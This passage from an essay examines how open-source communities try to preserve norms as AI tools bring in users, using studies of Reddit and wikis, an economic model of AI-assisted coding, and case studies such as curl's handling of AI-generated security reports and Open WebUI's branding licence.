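Users clearly still held the norm, since they pressed the point for more than two years. NobodyWho, another project built on llama.cpp, even advertises in *Notes on "Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama"* that it credits llama.cpp prominently and contributes regularly to the libraries it uses. But a bad reputation among specialists does little harm to a project if most of its users never hear about it, and disapproval did not stop Ollama from growing. It reported 8.9 million monthly users in July 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Open Source For You's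 *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026).

### Eternal September

The fear that growth destroys norms is older than AI. In the 1980s, most people reached Usenet, a network of discussion groups, through universities. Each September, new students arrived and broke its customs. Regular users corrected them, and within a few months most had learned the customs or left. Around 1993 and 1994, commercial services such as AOL began giving their customers access, and newcomers arrived all year. Regulars called this the "Eternal September".

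The argument that the same will happen to open-source communities runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn norms by taking part. They watch others, make mistakes and get corrected.
2. Teaching takes experienced members' time, and newcomers now arrive faster than those members can teach them.
3. AI tools let people use or change software without meeting its community, so many will never start learning.
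4. Norms that most people have not learned stop guiding behaviour.

The second and third premises describe different dangers. Newcomers could turn up and overwhelm the regulars, or they could never turn up at all. Someone who runs a local model and never posts does no harm to a project's discussions, but the project loses out because that person will probably never report a fault or answer a beginner's question.

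Usenet is weak evidence for the argument. Most accounts of its decline come from people who preferred it as it was, and spam and the rise of the web also drove users away. Researchers have since studied growth in other communities more carefully.

### Four studies of growing communities

Reddit used to subscribe new accounts automatically to a list of default forums. When it added a forum to the list, the forum gained a huge number of members who had not looked for it. This is close to a natural experiment, because Reddit's decision caused the growth.

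In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) studied NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories with the unusual norm that readers must treat every story as true when they comment. Reddit made it a default forum in 2014, and its membership rose from hundreds of thousands to millions. The dozen or so participants interviewed for the study described a community that had survived this growth without serious damage.

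The researchers attribute this to NoSleep's active, well-organised moderators, to ordinary members who felt responsible for the forum and dealt with rule-breakers themselves, and to software that caught or limited many violations. The study is small and may have missed people who left because they disliked the change.

Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, analysing over 45 million comments from ten Reddit forums before and after each became a default. Average votes on comments dipped at first, then recovered to their old level or higher. Complaints about low-quality content did not become more common, and the forums' language did not drift towards that of the rest of Reddit. Members did, however, concentrate their activity on a smaller share of the posts.

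Votes are an imperfect measure because the newcomers vote too. If they liked worse comments, scores could recover while the old standards disappeared. The results on language and complaints make that less likely. But Reddit also chose which forums to promote, and may have picked well-run ones.

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) tested whether newcomers had become worse. They classified a sample of about 2,100 newcomers by the quality of their first edits and found that the share who were trying to help had stayed roughly stable. But experienced editors, increasingly aided by automatic tools, were undoing more of the edits made by these well-meaning newcomers, and people whose first edits were undone were less likely to stay. Newer editors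 also found it harder to change the site's written rules.

Wikipedia had built these defences to cope with its rapid growth. The norms survived in that editors enforced them strictly, but fewer people were left to carry them on. The study is observational, so other causes may have contributed to the decline, such as a shortage of easy topics to write about.

TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated much of this analysis on more than 700 wikis hosted by Wikia. On average, these wikis also gained active contributors and then lost them, and newcomers whose edits were undone were again less likely to continue. Most of the wikis were far smaller than Wikipedia and did not have its elaborate automatic tools, so the tools cannot be the whole explanation.

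The two Reddit studies count against the second premise. With enough moderators and good software, a community can absorb newcomers faster than its regulars could teach them one by one. The wiki studies suggest that enforcing norms too harshly can do as much damage as failing to teach them.

Software projects probably resemble Wikipedia more than Reddit. A moderator can delete a bad comment in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that a reported flaw does not exist. OpenClaw's maintainers had to reject hundreds of invalid reports. None of the four studies measured whether people credit upstream work or return fixes, so they provide little evidence about those norms.

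### An economic model of AI-assisted coding

AI most changes the third premise, that people will bypass the community altogether. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing open-source packages along the way. The person may never learn which packages the agent used. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could affect the packages' maintainers.

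The model makes these assumptions:

1. A developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be.
2. The developer then decides whether to share it, which costs more because of packaging, documentation and upkeep.
3. A shared program brings its developer a reward for each user. This may be money, reputation or job offers.
4. Users choose a program and either deal with the project directly or leave that to an AI agent. Those who use an agent bring the developer no reward.
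5. Developers build new programs partly out of existing ones, so a better supply of software makes the next program cheaper.

AI encourages developers by making software cheaper to build, but it also takes away part of their reward. If v is the share of users who go through an agent, the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level. The number of shared programs falls by the same factor, because it is proportional to the reward divided by the cost of sharing.

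If 70% of users go through agents and the other quantities take the values Koren and colleagues prefer, the cost of building a program falls by only about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. The table applies their formulas to this case and to an earlier stage in which developers use AI but users still deal with projects directly.

| Outcome | Only developers use AI | 70% of users go through AI agents |
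| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that developers start | Up about 16% | Down about 74% |
| Programs they share | No change | Down 70% |
| Average quality of shared programs | Up about 5% | Down about 5% |
| Benefit to users | Up about 5% | Down about 36% |

In the second case, users have far fewer programs to choose from, so they end up worse off even though their tools are better. For developers to keep starting as many programs as before, the average reward per user could fall by no more than about 11%. That means each person who uses programs through an agent would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user.

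These figures depend heavily on the fourth assumption. Koren and colleagues also consider developers with some income that does not depend on how people use their software, such as grants or company contracts. If AI users brought in nothing, such income would have to make up at least 84% of the total. They think many open-source communities fall well short of this, but do not measure the share. They also cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. An employee whose job is to maintain a library is paid whether or not anyone visits its website.

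The model also assumes that AI doesn't change the work of sharing a program. If AI reduced the work of documentation and upkeep by 70% as well, the formula would give no fall in the number of shared programs. But AI can also add to that work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text.

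Some developers do not fit the model because they write software mainly for their own use, for pleasure or out of conviction. They might keep sharing it even if it attracted very few visitors, though perhaps with less patience for maintaining it.

### Evidence for and against the model

The best evidence for the model is that people are using some websites less than they used to. One study cited by Koren and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT.

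Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, is a more direct example. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported in early 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The model predicts this pattern. But this is one company, and Tailwind may be unusually exposed to a drop in visits if it finds most of its paying customers through its documentation.

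Neither example tests the main prediction, that developers will share fewer and worse programs. Koren and colleagues note that the amount of code people publish on GitHub is still rising, which is consistent with their prediction because they expect AI to increase the number of unused projects at first. A better test would count the new packages that other projects depend on over time, and compare fields where agents are common with fields where they are rare.

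The history of llama.cpp suggests that a project can survive when many of its users never interact with it directly. Millions of people used llama.cpp through Ollama, much as developers use a library through a coding agent. Yet llama.cpp attracted more than 450 contributors, and in February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which gave the work a corporate backer. Few projects are important enough to get such an offer, so this example offers little reassurance to the maintainer of a small library.

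Direct users report faults, correct the documentation and sometimes become maintainers. Money would replace only part of what they provide. Even if a company paid a maintainer every time an AI agent used a package, the maintainer might still have nobody to take over the project.

### The case for a larger user base

Supporters of free software have good reason to welcome these newcomers, because the movement wanted everyone to control their own computing, not just programmers. Stallman's argument relied on groups to protect people who cannot program, but many of them can now make small changes themselves with a coding agent. Someone who asks an agent to remove an annoying feature is exercising freedom 1, even if they never speak to the maintainers.

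In the July 2026 discussion, one of Ollama's defenders similarly wrote that people overlook how difficult and important a good interface is. Sleeping Robots grants that making llama.cpp usable by people who did not want to compile C++ was "a real contribution, briefly". Those people could not benefit from llama.cpp's licence until someone made the program easy to install.

The old norms also kept people out. Projects often expected newcomers to write good English, have plenty of free time and put up with blunt criticism. In GitHub's 2017 *Open Source Survey*, 95% of the respondents drawn at random from GitHub projects were men and 3% were women. Women are a minority in programming generally, so these norms cannot explain the whole gap, but they probably contributed to it. On Wikipedia, too, well-meaning newcomers left after regulars undid their work.

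Drawing on feminist and postcolonial scholars, Smith and colleagues argue that the people who define openness also decide whose participation counts. Participants in their workshop disagreed about whether to aim for wider openness or for access that people can use. Someone may be free to download a model but lack the hardware to run it or the skill to judge it, so having more users is not the same as having more people with control. Ollama's critics make this point about its model names. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Ollama listed much smaller models under the name "DeepSeek-R1", although DeepSeek had labelled them as distilled versions (other companies' models that it had trained to imitate R1). Some beginners therefore believed they were running the full model at home and blamed DeepSeek for the poor results.

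The charge of exclusion applies to some norms much more than others. If every fault report must include a technical trace, people who do not know how to produce one will be unable to report even serious problems. Crediting upstream work excludes nobody and takes a developer one sentence. Telling users plainly which model they are running helps beginners most, because experts can find out for themselves.

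## Ways of preserving norms and how they have worked

Users spent more than two years asking Ollama to credit llama.cpp, which it could have done in one sentence. Some developers no longer rely on goodwill to protect the norms they value. They have instead rewritten licences, restricted what strangers can contribute, handed projects to foundations, or published evidence that outsiders can check.

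### Licence terms: Open WebUI's branding clause

A licence can turn a norm into a legal duty. RAIL does this for harmful uses, and the chat interface Open WebUI has done it for credit. Its earlier BSD licence let anyone rename the program and sell it, provided they kept a copyright notice that few users would ever see. The current licence forbids people to alter, remove, obscure or replace the "Open WebUI" name and logo. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Open WebUI License 2025*, makes three exceptions:

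- installations with no more than 50 users in any 30-day period
- contributors who have had a substantial code change accepted and have written permission
- customers whose enterprise licence allows the change

Open WebUI dates the new terms to 19 April 2025 and version 0.6.6. The release notes for that version, copied in *Update ghcr.io/open-webui/open-webui Docker tag to v0.6.6* (2025), are dated 5 May. The developers probably changed the licence file in April and published the first release under it in May. Code up to version 0.6.5 keeps its old terms.

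Open WebUI's maintainers explain that some groups were "stripping out the branding, repackaging our work as their own". They say some of these sellers hid that the program was free, then asked its small team for fixes and support. The maintainers also openly give a commercial reason, which is that a visible name brings in the enterprise customers who pay for development. The project's front page advertises custom branding as part of the enterprise plan, so customers can now pay for an exemption from the rule.

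Critics object that the program is no longer open source. Open WebUI concedes that its licence would not meet OSI's criteria, though it still calls the terms permissive. The problem is that the clause restricts how people may modify the program. OSI's definition allows an author to require that modified versions carry a different name, but Open WebUI requires them to keep the original one. A duty to give credit would not in itself be an obstacle, since an early version of the BSD licence required a credit in advertisements and people still counted it as open source.

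The review site *is it really FOSS?* also objects, in its page *Open WebUI* (last updated in June 2025), that forks will struggle to survive if they have to display another project's name. Open WebUI's maintainers reply that anyone can fork version 0.6.5 without restriction. That is true, but anyone who does so has to write their own security fixes and new features, and the gap between the fork and Open WebUI grows with every release.

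The project's guidance is also stricter than the licence. It forbids companies from placing their own logo beside Open WebUI's, a practice the licence does not mention. It limits the contributor exception to people with a long record of work, whereas the licence requires only one substantial change. A court would rely on the licence, as the guidance states, but a cautious company will probably follow the stricter version.

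Some developers have complied. *The LQ.AI Atlas*, the documentation of a project built on Open WebUI, records that LQ.AI credits Open WebUI in its README and deployment guide. It also marks fixes that should go back upstream, which the licence does not require. Others have avoided the new terms. aiLabs.ar forked the program under the old licence to make *open chat*, and still thanks Open WebUI's creator by name on the project's page. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, marks Open WebUI as non-free, partly because its maintainers have doubts about how the project changed its licence.

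The clause was aimed at resellers, but its effect on them is unknown because nobody seems to have counted the unbranded copies on sale before and after April 2025. The clause is as hard to enforce as RAIL, especially for a small team.

### Contribution rules: curl's bug bounty

Maintainers have much more direct control over what they accept. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, complained of worthless AI-generated reports, and the project has changed its rules for security reports several times in a year.

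curl used to pay for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. In September 2025 a team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, later estimated that about one report in six had once described a real vulnerability, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 described an attack through a function that did not exist in curl, and included a faked debugging session.

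Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, lists what the team tried first:

1. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four of them did, and then people stopped admitting it.
2. The team banned offenders, who could simply open new accounts.
3. Stenberg shamed them in public, which reduced the number of bad reports but did not end them.

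The curl team stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. It also moved reporting from the website HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

By October, Stenberg (2026) could write in *ignore the slop* that the worthless reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. The evidence suggests that ending the bounty was not the reason. In early February Stenberg saw little sign that ending the payments had made a difference, and someone at the talk said that their own project, which had never paid for reports, had seen a 600% increase in bad ones. Asked later what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "the tooling changed", with better AI models finding real faults.

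*High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post, reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities is back at 15 to 16%, with twice as many reports as before. It also reports that maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and Django, described the same trend in a poll. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some people, but it cannot explain an improvement in projects that changed nothing.

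Good reports turned out to be harder to cope with than bad ones. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *The pressure*). By late October, about ten were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. If the team still had seven members, that would be ten reports per member each week, up from one every two weeks a year earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better ones take longer.

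curl's users have gained from this work. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the date forward, as announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

The curl team's latest response was to let outsiders help with security reports. Since 26 October, people who find a flaw of low or medium severity have had to report it in public on GitHub, where anyone can help to assess and repair it. Only more serious flaws stay private. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, more than 90% of reports in recent years fell below that threshold. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before users have a repaired version. Stenberg accepts this and says the maintainers are close to their limit. The policy is only weeks old, so it is too early to say whether outsiders will take on much of the work.

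curl has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Stenberg had noticed a steep rise in AI-assisted ones, and suspected that some people did not understand what their agents had written. The limit applies whether or not they used AI, so nobody has to prove anything about how a change was made.

### A ban and a voucher

Other projects have made rules about AI-generated code. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

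In August 2025, the terminal emulator Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose any help from AI. In early 2026, it added a rule that someone the project already trusts must vouch for newcomers before they can submit code.

Gentoo's ban lets maintainers reject AI-generated contributions without a long explanation, but they still have to recognise them or rely on contributors to be honest. Ghostty's disclosure rule has the same problem, and curl's experience with its disclosure form is discouraging. Requiring someone to vouch for a contributor avoids this problem because acceptance depends on the person rather than the tool, but it makes contributing harder for capable newcomers who don't know anybody in the project.

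A ban would also turn away useful work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 projects in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code, a coding agent, and 91.0% of those written by people. The agents' rate may be inflated because maintainers decide which agents' work to consider, but a gap of seven points is hardly a reason to refuse all agent-written work.

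Siddiq and colleagues examined 1,293 security-related pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers accepted these less often than the agents' other work and took longer to review them. Rejection correlated more with complexity and wordiness than with the security topic. This gives some support to curl's current rule that people should explain a problem briefly "in your own human voice" and not paste in long AI-generated text.

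Gentoo's approach would not have solved curl's problem, because refusing a vulnerability report, unlike refusing a patch, leaves the project with a known flaw. Stenberg argues that ignoring such a flaw because an AI model found it would betray curl's users.

### Governance: who decides

Open WebUI's team could change the project's licence because it controlled the project. Foundations exist partly to prevent unexpected changes like this. A company transfers a project's name and accounts to a foundation, a non-profit that sets rules about who makes decisions. Rival companies can then build on the project without fearing that its former owner will change the terms.

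The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to host projects for AI agents. For its first projects, Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data; Block contributed an agent called goose; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. A governing board that includes large member companies decides on budgets and new projects, while each project's maintainers still make its technical decisions.

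This arrangement protects a project better against one company than against several that want the same thing. It doesn't require anyone to credit upstream work or answer beginners' questions. Its main test will come when a large member wants something that a project's maintainers oppose. After one year, there is little evidence of how well it works.

Models are harder to govern collectively than code. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* studied how developers of 14 open language-model projects collaborate. The researchers searched Hugging Face for text-generation models, using base models that others had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 most downloaded in the previous month. They sorted these by the kind of organisation behind them, then chose varied cases and interviewed 17 developers. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a grassroots initiative,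 and included work by Norway's national library and a bank's venture arm.

Among the projects studied, some companies kept control centralised, some grassroots projects shared it widely, and most projects had fairly formal structures. Usually, a small, selected group did the early work, and many more people joined once the model was public. By then somebody had already chosen the training data and paid for the computing, so most outsiders can adapt a model but have little say in how it is made.

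BigScience is the main exception to control by a single organisation. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations helped build its BLOOM model, although Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government subsidised the supercomputer. A foundation hosts RWKV, another family of language models. Neither example shows that shared control is easy without a large sponsor.

Earlier research cited in the study found that people gather around a new model on Hugging Face and soon move on to the next. They mostly ask for support or documentation and seldom help to improve the model. This turnover is another obstacle to preserving norms, because a community that breaks up every few months has little chance to teach them.

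The study cannot show which form of governance preserves norms best, because the researchers did not compare the projects' outcomes. They also chose active, widely used models and spoke to their developers. Someone who had tried to join one of these projects and been turned away might have described it differently.

### Checkable evidence in place of reputation

People in a small community know which developers are careful, but newcomers do not, so some projects publish evidence that a stranger can check. The best of this evidence consists of assessment signals, which are hard for a careless developer to produce.

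curl is a good example. Its October 2026 slides list signed code changes and signed, reproducible releases. Its security policy explains where to report a flaw and promises that the team will give reasons for rejecting a report. Since the October change, outsiders can also see whether the team keeps that promise for minor flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, describes public labels that mark each report as awaiting assessment, harmless or a confirmed vulnerability. Anyone may dispute the verdict, and the team will look again if the argument is convincing.

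In November curl published the results of an outside search. Anthropic runs a free service that scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and one of curl's maintainers had signed up for it. On 5 November it sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts. The team sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
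| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still rated the reports as high quality, because most described some real fault. For someone choosing software, a published scan is more useful than a statement that the developers take security seriously. Publishing the results may also make curl look worse than a project that has never been scanned or whose results are private.

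AI tools have started to offer some of the same evidence. Open WebUI tells people to report vulnerabilities privately through GitHub, and OpenClaw has published a target for fixing critical flaws. But the comparison of Python projects found that a policy file alone is weak evidence.

Published assessments can help people check claims of openness. Open WebUI describes its licence as permissive, but the website "is it really FOSS?" gives the verdict "Nope!", and ScanCode LicenseDB classes the licence as "Proprietary Free". Nixpkgs also concluded that the program is not free software, so a buyer can draw on three separate reviews. Assessments go out of date, and a verdict from June 2025 may miss later changes. There is little evidence about how many people consult them before installing a program.

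### Comparing the four

| Instrument | What it can enforce | Who does the work | Whom it may shut out | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence terms | The conduct of anyone who copies the program, if the owner goes to court | Owners who look for breaches, and companies that try to comply | People who will only use or distribute free software | Some projects comply with Open WebUI's clause, but its effect on resellers is unknown |
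| Contribution rules | What maintainers accept | Maintainers, and contributors who follow the rules | Newcomers without contacts, and people who need AI to write good English | curl's early rules mostly failed, and its latest is too new to judge |
| Foundations | Who controls a project's name and shared decisions | Member companies and project leaders | People and small firms without a seat on the board | The Agentic AI Foundation is too young to judge |
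| Checkable evidence | Nothing directly, but users can refuse a tool without it | Developers who produce it, and users who check it | Small projects without the time to produce it | Useful to skilled users, with little known about anyone else |

Only a licence reaches people who never contact the project, so it suits the norm of crediting upstream work. It is much less suited to getting people to report faults or help beginners, because courts cannot order someone to be a thoughtful community member. Contribution rules apply only to people who get in touch, so they do nothing about a company that takes the code without contacting the project.

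The four instruments do the least to preserve the norm of helping newcomers. None of them requires it, and a maintainer who spends the week sorting vulnerability reports has less time for it. Vouchers and limits on contributions may also discourage well-meaning newcomers, as strict enforcement seems to have done on the wikis.

The time and money a measure requires also matter, because the typical project is tiny. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told the audience that the median project has one maintainer. A lone volunteer can ban AI-generated code in an afternoon, but is unlikely to have the time to set up reproducible releases or the money to join a foundation's board. Small projects may therefore choose the rules that are quickest to adopt, even when those rules keep out potential maintainers.
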